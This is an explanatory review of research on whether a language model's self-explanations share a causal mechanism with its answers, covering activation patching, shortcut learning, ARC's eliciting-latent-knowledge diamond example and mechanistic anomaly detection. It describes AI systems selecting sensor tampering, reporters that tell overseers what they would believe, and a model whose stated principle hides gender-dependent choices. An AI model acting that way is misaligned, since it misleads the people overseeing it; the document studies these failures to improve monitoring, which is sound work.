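# When Two Outputs of One Network Share a Mechanism and When They Merely Correlate

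## What it means for two outputs to share a mechanism

A neural network often produces two outputs about the same matter. A language model, the type of network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, may answer a question and then justify the answer, take an action and then describe it, or make a claim and state its confidence as a percentage. The justification, the description and the percentage are reports, which are outputs about the model's own answer, action or internal state. A report in which the model gives its reasons for an answer is a self-explanation.

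A network's report on its own action usually agrees with the action, and this can happen for two reasons. Both outputs may depend on one quantity inside the network, or separate computations may happen to give matching results. The two cases can look the same on ordinary inputs but differ when conditions change. If one quantity drives both the action and the report, changing it changes both, but a separately computed report can stay the same when the action changes.

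### How a transformer produces text

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). A forward pass runs the sequence through the network once, from the first layer to the last, and produces a prediction of the next token.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the description of this process that later work on transformer internals builds on. Each position has a vector called the residual stream. It starts as an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the token at that position, with hundreds of entries in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. Each layer, of which GPT-3 has 96, reads from this vector and adds its own result to it. Whatever a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it, so at any depth the stream is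 the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far.

A layer has two parts, attention and a feedforward part. Attention moves information between positions. *Formulation* (Loftus, Ripa and Troitskii, 2024) describes attention at a given position as going through that position and every earlier one, converting each vector into a form that the stream can hold, weighting it by a score and adding it in. The feedforward part then works on each position separately. After the last layer, the network multiplies the vector at the final position by a fixed "unembedding" matrix, which yields one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A higher logit means a higher probability for that token. The software picks a token, appends it to the sequence and starts the next forward pass.

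A network's activations are the numbers its parts produce on a given input. A quantity that the activations encode is called an internal variable, and it need not appear in the text. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives an example in which the internal variable is an animal's identity. The company's model Claude was given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" is in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the researchers found an activation pattern for it partway through the network. When they replaced that pattern with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6.

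A model that writes a report after an answer can draw on two sources. One is the text of the answer, which is now part of the input. The other is the activations at earlier positions, which attention can still reach, although each layer can read only what lower layers wrote there. The architecture does not force the model to use those activations in its report. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) makes this point about self-explanations, which come from a further forward pass that takes the answer as input and could construct a plausible story from the answer alone.

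### Four causal arrangements

Suppose a multiple-choice question comes with a hint that names option C. The model outputs C and a statement that the hint influenced its answer. At least four arrangements could make these two outputs agree.

The hint may affect the two outputs through separate computations that don't interact. One uses the hint to produce the answer, and the other produces a sentence about hints because a hint is present. Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM Introspection Need to Rule Out Causal Bypassing*, use nearly the same case to illustrate what they call causal bypassing, where a change to the model produces an accurate report through a path that does not include the state the report describes.

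In a different arrangement, one internal variable feeds both outputs. The network encodes which option the hint named, and both the answer and the statement about the hint depend on that encoding.

The answer may also cause the report through the text. After the model prints "C", that "C" becomes part of its input, and the model writes whatever would normally justify C. Such a report would change if the answer changed, but it need not depend on anything that produced the answer.

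Finally, the report may come first and cause the action. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which is called chain of thought, and the answer can then depend on what they wrote. Here the two outputs agree because the report serves as a kind of instruction for the action.

These arrangements can coexist in one model and even in one response. In a self-explanation, the conclusion might come from the printed answer and the mention of the hint from an internal variable.

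### Correlation and common causes

The general problem is older than neural networks. Hans Reichenbach, a philosopher of science, proposed a principle about it in *The Direction of Time*, which appeared in 1956 after his death. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) states it, the principle concerns two events A and B that occur together more often than chance would allow:

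p(A and B) > p(A) × p(B)

If neither event causes the other, the principle holds that some earlier event C causes both. It also holds that C accounts for the whole correlation:

p(A and B | C) = p(A | C) × p(B | C)

The same equation must hold when C is absent, and C must make each of A and B more probable. Reichenbach described the equation by saying that C "screens off" A from B. This means that if you already know whether C occurred, learning whether A occurred tells you nothing more about B.

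Hans Reichenbach's example is a travelling theatre troupe whose two leading actors eat at the same restaurants. Suppose the food is tainted on 10% of nights, and each actor falls ill with probability 0.8 on those nights and 0.1 on the others. Each actor is then ill on 17% of nights. If their illnesses were unrelated, both would be ill on 2.89% of nights, but both are actually ill on 7.3%. On nights when the food is tainted, both are ill 64% of the time, which is exactly 0.8 × 0.8, so the food explains the excess. The food was not necessarily to blame on any particular night, though. When both actors are ill, the probability that the food was tainted is about 0.88, and the remaining cases are coincidence.

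Two outputs of one network both depend on the input, which can act as a common cause. Across a varied set of inputs, almost any two competent outputs about the same matter will therefore correlate, whatever happens inside the network. *Don't Ask* (2026) cites work in which classifiers that saw only the input, and none of the model's internal states, matched several published results on model introspection.

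Holding the input constant does not help much either. If a researcher obtains the answer and the report from the same prompt in two fresh conversations, any remaining variation comes from random token sampling, which is independent between the conversations. The answer and the report are therefore statistically independent given the prompt, whatever the network's internal arrangement, so the test cannot distinguish one arrangement from another.

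Whether an internal variable screens off two outputs from each other is an unreliable test of whether it is their common cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Confusions Involving the Common Cause Principle* points out that some common causes fail to screen off their effects and that some variables that screen off are not common causes. For instance, if A and B have two common causes, they can remain correlated after a researcher controls for only one of those causes. And if Y screens off X from Z, Y may cause both, or X may cause Y, which then causes Z.

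Researchers can distinguish a shared mechanism from a mere correlation by intervening. A falling barometer and a storm correlate because low pressure causes both, but forcing the mercury down would not bring on a storm. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen, 2026) explains the standard notation for this difference. P(X | Y) describes X among cases where Y happens to have a certain value, while P(X | do(Y)) describes X when someone sets Y to that value, which cuts Y off from its usual causes. In a neural network, a researcher can set a variable this way by activation patching, which replaces an activation with one from another run.

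### A toy network

A small network shows how observation can completely fail to distinguish a shared mechanism from a correlation. The network has two inputs, x1 and x2, each 0 or 1, and two hidden units, h1 and h2. The unit h1 copies x1, and h2 copies x2. The network's action copies h1. Its report copies h2 in one design and h1 in the other. Throughout training, x1 and x2 are equal, and each value occurs half the time.

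| Run | h1 | h2 | Action | Report that copies h2 | Report that copies h1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 = 0, x2 = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x1 = 1, x2 = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x1 = 0, x2 = 0, h1 set to 1 by hand | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| x1 = 0, x2 = 0, h2 set to 1 by hand | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Training data can contain only the top two rows. In those rows, the action is 1 half the time, as is each report, and the action and either report are 1 together half the time, where independence would give a quarter. Each report's correlation with the action is exactly 1. Training that rewards correct reports therefore rewards both designs equally, and a report that copies h2 is a shortcut, a rule that works on the training data for a reason that fails elsewhere. Screening off doesn't identify the mechanism either. In this data, h2 screens off the action from either report, because knowing h2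 is enough to know all the other values, even though h2 has no effect on the action.

The third row distinguishes the designs. Setting h1 to 1 changes the action and the report that copies h1, but the report that copies h2 stays at 0.

An unusual input with x1 = 1 and x2 = 0 would also show that a report copying h2 has a separate origin from the action. But if the network had a third hidden unit, h3, that copied x1 as h1 does, and the report copied h3, the report would match the action on every possible input, including those that never occurred in training. We could then detect the separate origin only by setting h1 by hand and leaving h3 alone.

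In another possible design, the report copies the printed action. Setting h1 to 1 still changes the report, because it changes the action that is printed. To distinguish this design from one in which the report copies h1 directly, the researcher has to set h1 to 1 while keeping the printed action at 0. The report is then 1 if it copies h1 and 0 if it copies the printed action.

Something close to the toy case occurs in Claude. Anthropic gave the model a passage in Spanish and asked it, in separate runs, to name the language, name a famous author who wrote in it, and continue the passage. Normally all the outputs are consistent with the language being Spanish. The researchers then replaced the activation pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model now named French as the language and Victor Hugo as the author, but it continued the passage in fluent Spanish. The pattern was a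 cause of the model's statement about the language but had no visible effect on the language it wrote in.

### What counts as sharing

A shared mechanism is an internal variable that the network computes after reading the input and that causally affects both outputs. If one output comes after the other, some of the variable's effect on the later output must bypass the text of the earlier one.

Requiring the network to compute the variable after reading the input rules out the prompt and training, two common causes that are always present. Morris and Plunkett quote a paper by Betley and colleagues on models that describe their own learned tendencies. That paper leaves open whether the description depends on the tendency at run time or whether the two are separate effects of the same training data. A model that had memorised the statement that it seeks risk would keep making it after the tendency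 was gone.

Requiring a causal effect rules out variables that are present in the network but don't affect its outputs. An activation pattern can track a decision made elsewhere in the network, which Anthropic compares to a scoreboard that follows a game without affecting it. A classifier could read the decision from such a pattern with perfect accuracy, even though changing the pattern would not change the decision or the outputs.

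Two outputs share a mechanism only with respect to a particular variable. Every output of a transformer passes through the same embedding and unembedding matrices, so in a loose sense all outputs share machinery, and a claim that two outputs "use the same circuits" means little unless it specifies the variable. In the Spanish passage example, naming the language and naming an author share a mechanism with respect to the pattern that the researchers edited, but continuing the passage does not share it. All three may still share other variables, such as the topic of the passage.

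Another of Anthropic's experiments nevertheless gives fairly specific evidence of sharing. The prompts asked for the capital, language, continent and currency of France, and the same edit, from "France" to "China", changed the four answers to Beijing, Chinese, Asia and yuan. An edit that only pushed the model towards the word "China" would not have produced "yuan", so the later computations must have used the country to work out each answer. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), which reports these experiments, suggests that training might lead to this arrangement because a common format lets the network write an intermediate result once for many processes to read.

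Whether two outputs share a mechanism also depends on how finely we compare them. If they use different directions in the same layer's activations, comparing whole layers will show overlap, but a finer comparison will not. When the outputs come from separate conversations, sharing a mechanism means that the same parts of the network compute the variable in each run, since no single activation feeds both.

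Sharing a mechanism also comes in degrees. If the toy network's report is 0.7 × h1 + 0.3 × h2, it always equals the action on training data, so their correlation is 1. But raising h1 from 0 to 1 by hand, with h2 held at 0, changes the action by 1 and the report by only 0.7.

Measurements in real models look more like this blend than the pure cases. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, trained language models to make choices for fictional characters with hidden preferences, then asked the models in separate conversations to report how much weight they gave each attribute. For each model, they estimated how much every component of the newly trained parameters mattered to the choices and to the reports, and compared the two profiles on a scale where 1 means the same profile and 0 means no similarity. Models with accurate reports averaged 0.34, well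 short of 1, and their scores varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.26. Models with inaccurate reports averaged 0.08. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, likewise found a difference of degree. They measured how closely the effects of the same edits on behaviour and on explanations were correlated, and found a correlation of 0.89 in one model and 0.527 in another that was trained differently.

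### Shared and accurate are different properties

A report can share a cause with the action and still be false. In the toy network, a report equal to 1 − h1 depends entirely on h1, the variable that drives the action, and changes whenever h1 does, yet it is wrong every time. The report that copies h2 is right on every training input, even though it shares no internal variable with the action.

Atkinson and colleagues use "faithfulness" to mean that a model's self-description matches its behaviour, and "grounding" to mean that the description arises from the process it describes. They reserve "introspection" for reports that have both properties. They also raise the possibility of a "correct confabulator", a model whose reports are accurate but come from an ungrounded mechanism. Some of their accurate models had low similarity scores and might be of this kind, although a low score is weak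 evidence on its own. Morris and Plunkett give the human example of a person who has read about the availability heuristic, which is judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. That person may correctly guess that they are using the heuristic without having noticed it at work.

*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) also separates accuracy from grounding, as two of four criteria it adopts from the researcher Jack Lindsey. Another criterion requires that the state influence the report inside the network, so that the model is not simply inferring its state from its own earlier text. The last requires that the report come from a representation of the state, rather than from a direct translation of the state into words.

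*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), which concerns tools that put a network's activations into words, argues that a state can cause a report without being its subject. The paper borrows an old puzzle from the philosophy of mind. Dogs cause people to think "dog", but a blow to the head may also cause that thought, and the thought is still not about the blow. A report can be true or false of a state only if it is about that state, and knowing what caused the report does not settle what it is about.

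False reports can also be systematic. In Atkinson and colleagues' experiments, two smaller models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, learned to choose well for the characters, but the weights they reported correlated negatively with their own choices. The researchers could not explain this. The pattern would appear if the choices and reports depended on a shared variable that entered the reports with the wrong sign, or if the reports came from a separate mechanism whose output happened to correlate negatively with the choices.

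## How training produces reports that match without a shared cause

Training adjusts a network according to its outputs, so it could not favor either of the toy network's two reports over the other. The same thing happens in ordinary image classifiers, where it is easier to see.

### Shortcut learning

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, grouped a wide range of failures under the name "shortcut learning". In their simplest example, they trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. During training, the stars were always in the top right or bottom left and the moons in the top left or bottom right. The network learned to classify the pictures by position, where a person would use shape. It classified new pictures with the same layout correctly, but did no better than guessing when the layout changed.

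A network could have separated the training pictures by shape, position or the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller). Developers usually test a network on a random sample of the data held out of training, which catches a network that has only memorised its training pictures. But the test pictures have the same layout, so a network that uses any of these rules will pass. To tell the rules apart, developers need pictures for which the rules give different answers, such as a star in the top left.

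Geirhos and colleagues also describe a network that detected pneumonia well in X-rays from some hospitals but poorly in X-rays from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan, and could predict pneumonia reasonably well from that hospital's pneumonia rate. A larger dataset does not necessarily solve the problem. For example, most cows stand on grass, so more photographs of cows will mostly show grass too.

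### Shortcuts in reports

Let x be an input, z(x) the internal variable that drives the model's action on that input, and y the label that the trainers give as the correct report. Training typically minimises the average of this loss over the training inputs:

loss = −log p(y | x)

Here p(y | x) is the probability the model assigns to the labelled report. z does not appear in the formula. Suppose one version of a model computes its report from z(x), and another computes it from some other feature of x. If both assign the same probabilities on every training input, they have the same loss. Which version training produces then depends on which computation is easier for that network to learn.

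The input may also predict labels taken from the model's own activations, so using such labels does not remove the problem. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) showed this in *Can LLMs Introspect?* for an experiment by Ji-An and colleagues, who chose a direction in a model's activations and sorted sentences into two groups by how strongly they activated it. They then put some labelled sentences in the prompt and had the model label new ones. The model did well, which they took as evidence that it could monitor its own activations.

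Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the sentences' embeddings alone, so the classifiers had no access to anything the network's layers had computed. For directions based on the main patterns of variation in the activations, these classifiers matched or beat the model. For directions based on a classifier of right and wrong actions, the researchers shuffled the moral labels before choosing the direction, so that it no longer tracked the sentences' meaning. The model's accuracy then fell almost to the level of always giving the more common label. This drop does not prove that the model lacked access to its activations, because an arbitrary direction may be harder to learn from a few examples, but the model's original success did not require such access.

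The same problem appeared in a test of whether models can report the strength of their beliefs. The labels measured how strongly a model's activations favoured a fact it had learned, such as Paris being the capital of France, when the prompt contradicted it. Each label had one of three values. Gemma 3 27B predicted them with 48% accuracy, while a classifier given only the embeddings of two names, such as "France" and "Rome", reached 57%.

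### Eliciting latent knowledge

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), illustrates the problem with an imaginary AI that guards a diamond in a vault. Its predictor takes the first part of a camera's video and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts the rest of the video. The system then searches for actions whose predicted videos look good to people.

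Some of those actions might let a thief take the diamond while the camera shows a fake image of it. To predict the fake image, the predictor would presumably have to represent the tampering in its internal state. The developers therefore add a second output, the reporter, which has access to that state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the vault. They train it on simple situations where people can be sure of the answer, and hope it will also answer correctly in situations people cannot follow.

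Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. Both descriptions assume the predictor and the human each reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables in which arrows show which variables depend on which. The predictor's variables might specify what is at every point in space, while the human's might include a single variable for where the diamond is. The "direct translator" computes the human's variable from the predictor's variables. The "human simulator" reports what a person would conclude from seeing the predicted video and the actions.

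| Situation | Is the diamond in the vault? | What a person would believe | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing happens (in training data) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Obvious theft (in training data) | No | No | No | No |
| Theft behind a faked video (not in training data) | No | Yes | No | Yes |

The direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers on the training data, so they have the same loss. Labeling mistakes would favor the simulator. If people mislabel one training video in a hundred, a perfect human simulator repeats the mistake and matches every label, while a perfect direct translator matches only 99% of them.

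Only the direct translator's report of the diamond's location shares a mechanism with the predicted video. The human simulator is closer to a report that copies the printed action, because it uses the predictor's output and not the variables that produced it.

An obvious remedy is better training data. ARC considered having a person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and supply the labels. The operator might exploit one of a hundred software weaknesses that an ordinary observer would not think to check. The labels would then expose a reporter that simulates an ordinary observer, but not one that simulates a person who checks all hundred. That second reporter would still miss an attack based on physics no human understands.

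ARC also considered using AI assistants to extend human understanding, so that people could label harder cases. But training a predictor might capture facts about the world much more efficiently than any process that people can follow, in which case the predictor would still depend on facts that the labellers lacked. Another proposal was to search for the change to the human's Bayes net that would make it predict best, and have people adopt it. But the best-predicting net might have no variable for "diamond", and people would not know how to read an answer from it.

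Christiano and colleagues accept that real networks do not reason with tidy Bayes nets, but they want a method that works in the worst case, and such a method should not fail in a simple case that could occur. They also doubt that a messier predictor would make an honest reporter easier to train. Their argument establishes that a low training loss is not evidence for the direct translator. It does not establish how often training would produce a human simulator, and they say it is not obvious which reporter training would find.

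### Whether different mechanisms can always be told apart

Inspecting the predictor might separate the two reporters even if training cannot. The predictor seems to use different internal mechanisms when an image of a diamond comes from a real diamond and when it comes from tampering. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* examines whether an efficient procedure can always detect such a difference, and uses prime numbers to show how detection might fail.

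Fermat's test is a quick check for whether a number n is prime. It picks a random whole number a smaller than n and passes n if a^n leaves remainder a when divided by n, which mathematicians write as:

a^n ≡ a (mod n)

Every prime passes for every a. Most composite numbers fail for most choices of a, but a few, called Carmichael numbers, pass for all of them. The smallest is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17.

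A prime p passes because a^(p−1) ≡ 1 (mod p) whenever p does not divide a, and multiplying both sides by a gives the test's condition. The number 561 passes because subtracting 1 from each of its prime factors, 3, 11 and 17, gives 2, 10 and 16, which all happen to divide 560. So a^560 leaves remainder 1 when divided by any of these factors that does not divide a. Whether or not a factor divides a, a^561 and a leave the same remainder when divided by it. Since this is true for all three factors, a^561 and a also leave the same remainder when divided by 561.

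A network that had learned only Fermat's test would run the same steps on the composite number 561 as on the prime 563 and give the same output. None of its internal variables would have to encode whether the number is prime, so even an ideal reporter might find nothing to translate. Searching for numbers that pass the test makes this more dangerous. If someone wants a prime with an extra property that is rare among primes but common among composite numbers, the search may well return a Carmichael number such as 561. Similarly, a search for actions that lead to good-looking videos could select tampering.

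The Rabin–Miller test is a better test for primes. It uses the fact that 1 and −1 are the only square roots of 1 modulo an odd prime. For example, 2^280 leaves remainder 1 when divided by 561, so if 561 were prime, 2^140 would leave remainder 1 or 560. It leaves 67, so 561 is composite.

The primality example is therefore not a true counterexample, and the post's author knew of no function with two clearly different mechanisms that no known efficient procedure could distinguish. It would also be odd for a hidden structure to affect a computation's output without leaving any detectable trace. Even so, the author put only about a 20% chance on some formal version of the claim being both true and strong enough to rule out tampering. The claim would have to hold for every possible computation, and a failure to find counterexamples is weak evidence when nobody has defined "distinct mechanisms"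 precisely. Even if a good test exists, training may not find it. Mathematicians knew Fermat's test for centuries before they found a reliable and efficient alternative in the 1970s.

If some mechanisms cannot be distinguished efficiently, rewarding honest reports would not help, because training cannot produce a computation that does not exist. The Alignment Research Center suggests alternatives for that case, such as making sensors so hard to fool that protecting the diamond is easier than faking its image.

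### Whether an output occurs for the normal reason

ARC's main proposal for using differences between mechanisms is mechanistic anomaly detection. Developers start with trusted situations in which the diamond appears on camera because it is there, and find an explanation of how the predictor's internal computation produces that appearance. When the predictor later shows a diamond in a new situation, they check whether the same explanation applies.

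The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* gives the example of a thief who swaps a diamond for a fake between two frames of video. The image normally stays the same because light keeps reflecting off a stable arrangement of atoms, but during the theft it stays the same because the thief designed the fake to look identical.

In the formal version, f(x) is a number that measures some property of the model's output on input x, such as how safe the diamond appears. Across the trusted inputs, f varies around an average, E[f]. For a new input x*, the detector has to estimate how much of the difference f(x*) − E[f] comes from the usual causes of variation in f. Whether an input is anomalous depends on whether the model processes it in the normal way, so an unusual input may pass and an ordinary-looking one may be anomalous.

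The Alignment Research Center lists pairs of mechanisms in language models that researchers could use to test detectors. In one pair, a person in a text answers two versions of a question consistently. The model may have made the answers match because it identified the questions as the same, or it may have produced the same answer twice by coincidence. A detector that could separate these cases would directly test whether two outputs share a mechanism.

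Experiments so far have had mixed results. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained detectors on the internal features of language models with deliberately unusual behaviour. Some detectors worked very well on some tasks, but none worked on every model and task. They concluded that the method might suit low-stakes uses but was not ready for high-stakes ones.

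According to *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a later account by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), nobody has turned this theory into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and the work is "mostly on the back burner". The researcher also notes that most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so that no efficient observer can learn anything from its code beyond its inputs and outputs. If a network's weights could hide a mechanism in this way, inspecting the finished network would be hopeless in the worst case, so ARC hopes to watch mechanisms form during training.

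### The privileged access test

A more practical approach is to compare a model's reports about itself with a second model's reports about it. If the reports depend only on patterns that any capable observer could learn, the second model should do equally well with the same training. If the first model does better, it may be using information about itself that the second model lacks. Researchers call this privileged access.

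Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran this comparison on three kinds of explanation in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. They used interpretability methods to produce labels about a fixed target model. They then trained several explainer models, including a copy of the target, on those labels and tested them on new cases.

In one task, the explainer received a direction from the target's activations and had to describe the text that activates it. The researchers inserted the direction into the explainer's input as if it were a token, first applying a learned conversion if the two models' vectors differed in length. In another task, they patched the target's activations, for example by copying some from a run on "Rome is the capital of" into a run on "Paris is the capital of". The explainer had to predict whether the target's answer would change, and to what. The last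 task used multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "The answer is B", and the explainer had to predict what the target would answer without the hint.

The table shows the percentage of explanations that exactly matched the label in the patching and hint tasks. When the target was Qwen3-8B, the other explainer was Llama-3.1-8B, and vice versa.

| Task | Target | Target explains itself | Other model explains it |
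|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of patching | Qwen3-8B | 64.0 | 54.1 |
| Effect of patching | Llama-3.1-8B | 48.6 | 41.7 |
| Effect of removing a hint | Qwen3-8B | 83.4 | 58.1 |
| Effect of removing a hint | Llama-3.1-8B | 63.8 | 56.7 |

Each model explained itself better than the other model explained it, so one model being better at the task can't fully account for the result. Training was essential, though. Without it, Qwen3-8B scored 5.0% on its own patching results and 8.9% on its own hint results.

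A language model graded how well descriptions of directions in Llama-3.1-8B matched reference descriptions. Llama-3.1-8B, describing its own directions, scored 76.2 out of 100, and Qwen3-8B scored 70.3. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored between 63.9 and 74.1, depending on how the researchers converted activations between it and Llama-3.1-8B. Self-explanation also needed less data. With 0.8% of the training features, Llama-3.1-8B reached 71% to 89% of its final score on four measures, while Qwen3-8B reached 24% to 66%.

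### What else could give a model an advantage

These results suggest that the explainer reuses some of the computation that produces the target's behaviour. In the hint task, for example, the copy of the target could work out its own answer to the question without the hint. The same parts of the network would then compute that answer both when the target responds and when the explainer predicts the response. Singh and colleagues call this process "self-simulation" when discussing earlier work by Binder and colleagues.

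But a better score does not show which variable the explainer uses. A model might find some questions hard and change its answers to those questions more often when it is given a hint. Its copy could learn to predict the hint's effect from its own estimate of difficulty, even if that estimate had no influence on the original answer. Another model would estimate difficulty differently and predict the effect less accurately. The copy's advantage would be real, but it would come from a correlation within the model.

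Compatible activations explain at least part of the advantage in describing directions. Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, two close relatives of the target, scored 77.0 and 77.1, no worse than the target's own 76.2. When Li and colleagues used Gemma-2-9B as the target, its instruction-tuned relative scored 57.1% and the target itself 43.5%. Explainers generally performed better the more similar their activations were to the target's. Singh and colleagues argue that this kind of advantage follows from the architecture, since a model already works in its own activation format, while another model must first learn to translate it.

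The explainers depended little on the activation they received when explaining patching results. When Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B without that activation, its score on its own patching results fell only from 64.0% to 59.9%, still above the 54.1% that Llama-3.1-8B scored with the activation. Much of the self-explainer's success must therefore have come from the text and from what the network already contained.

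This test also differs from ordinary self-explanation because the target stayed fixed while its copy changed during training, so the explainer and the model it explained were no longer quite the same network. Guo and colleagues found that explanations can come to track a model's current behaviour even when the training labels describe its earlier behaviour. Showing that an answer and its report share a variable would still require an intervention inside one network.

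### Mixed results from other comparisons

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes the evidence on whether the advantage exists as mixed. In one study it covers, Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and it did so better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. In another, Song and colleagues found that models' judgements about whether sentences were grammatical tracked their own word probabilities no better than they tracked other models' probabilities.

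*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its own answers were more useful for predicting its behaviour than explanations from other models that had given the same answers, even when those models were stronger. The models had not been trained on explanation labels for the study. Some could have benefited from access to their own written reasoning, but the advantage also appeared in the Gemma 3 family, which did not produce such reasoning.

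In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) present the most direct challenge to Li and colleagues' result. They trained models to predict whether a specific edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour, such as whether renaming a function's parameters would change how the model describes the function. To get the labels, they made the edits and measured how often the behaviour occurred before and after.

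One experiment trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the same 23,944 examples about Qwen, and a second trained both on the same number of examples about Llama. The tests used 1,497 new claims about Qwen and 1,392 about Llama. Neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model predicted it.

Karvonen and colleagues are unsure why their result differs. The effect may be fragile, since Binder and colleagues also found no advantage when they used hints, although they tested different models. Alternatively, a model may have to learn the target's general habits before information from its own internals becomes useful. It would learn those habits quickly for a single type of hint but slowly for thousands of different prompt edits. If that is right, the model's advantage in predicting itself should appear as the training set grows.

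## What inputs and outputs alone can show

Some tests do not require looking at a network's activations. One compares a model's predictions about itself with another model's predictions about it. Others change the input, or some text the model has written, and check whether the answer and the explanation respond consistently. Researchers can run many of these tests on commercial models whose internals they cannot see.

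### Noise and word importance

In an early study of this question, *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020) trained T5, a language model with 220 million parameters, to give an answer and an explanation together. For a question about what people are trying to do when they eat a hamburger with friends, the model had to choose "have fun" over "tasty" and "indigestion" and explain why. They pointed out that a large network could learn to answer questions and to imitate human explanations without using any shared information.

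Their first test, robustness equivalence, adds random noise to the embeddings of the input words. If the noise ruins the answer but not the explanation, or the reverse, the two cannot be strongly linked. To score the explanations, the researchers measured how much they helped other trained models find the right answer:

quality = accuracy(question and explanation) − accuracy(question alone)

On one set of commonsense questions, answers and explanations both held up until the noise variance reached 15, and both had broken down by 20, when the explanation for a question about a hamburger was "a hamburger is a hamburger". Breaking down at similar noise levels is weak evidence that the two are linked, because noise that makes a question unreadable would ruin two unrelated computations at about the same level.

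The second test, feature importance agreement, checks whether the same input words matter for both outputs. The researchers scored each word by how much a tiny change in its embedding would change the logits of the answer and, separately, those of the explanation. They then masked the 10%, 20% or 30% of words that mattered most for one output, retrained the model on the masked text, and measured how much worse the other output became. Masking the words important to the explanation hurt the answers more than masking random words did, and masking the words important to the answer also hurt the explanations. This evidence is more specific than the noise result, but it doesn't establish a shared mechanism, because two separate computations could both depend on the word "friends".

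Wiegreffe and colleagues present both properties as necessary but not sufficient for a faithful explanation. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, add that the thresholds for counting two outputs as similar were loose, which may have made the tests easier to pass. Their measure, CC-SHAP, estimates how much each input word contributes to the answer and to the explanation by hiding random sets of words and recording how the output probabilities change. It then compares the two sets of contributions. When they ran CC-SHAP and several earlier tests on the same 11 models, the results often disagreed, so passing one test is weak evidence of passing another.

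### Whether an explanation helps predict other answers

More recent work often tests whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do, a property called simulatability. If a model diagnoses heart disease and cites the patient's age, an observer might expect a different diagnosis for a younger patient who is otherwise identical.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues tested 18 models this way in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They used 7,000 pairs of similar questions from datasets on subjects such as diabetes, income and moral dilemmas. Five other models predicted how the tested model would answer the second question in each pair. They did this once with only its answer to the first question, and once with its explanation as well. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation provides:

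gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 80%, the gain is 0.1 / 0.3, or about 33%. Explanations from each of the 18 models raised accuracy, by between 3.8 and 10.8 percentage points, which corresponds to gains of 11% to 36.5%.

The gain varied by subject, from 6.0% on moral dilemmas to 42.8% on diabetes. Between about 5% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between staying on course, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It stayed on course and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it swerved.

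A high gain does not require a shared mechanism. A model's own explanations were only slightly more useful than those from models in other families. The other models' explanations produced most of the gain, even though nothing inside the first model could have affected them. The table shows averages for the top three models in each family.

| Model family | Gain from own explanations | Gain from another model's explanations |
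|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Only the remaining 1.7 to 4.3 points could reflect something specific to the model that gave the answer. Mayne and colleagues suggest that models may be able to observe their own reasoning, or that they may have learned facts about themselves during training.

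A low gain is ambiguous too, because it depends on the observer. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, had language models predict the decisions of text classifiers. The classifier had got half of the test cases wrong, so an observer that always chose the correct category would have scored 0.5. Observers that saw only the category names, with no examples or explanations, scored above 0.7 on several datasets. In one task, one explanation method presented words such as "Professor" as evidence against the category "dentist", while another presented words such as "teeth" as evidence for it. The observers' average score was 0.712 with either method, which suggests that they mostly solved the task themselves. Hiding the category names created a different problem, because the best "explanation" then just revealed them. Karvonen and colleagues trained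 models to explain their own behaviour and found that the explanations helped weak observers but misled strong ones with specific predictions that were often wrong.

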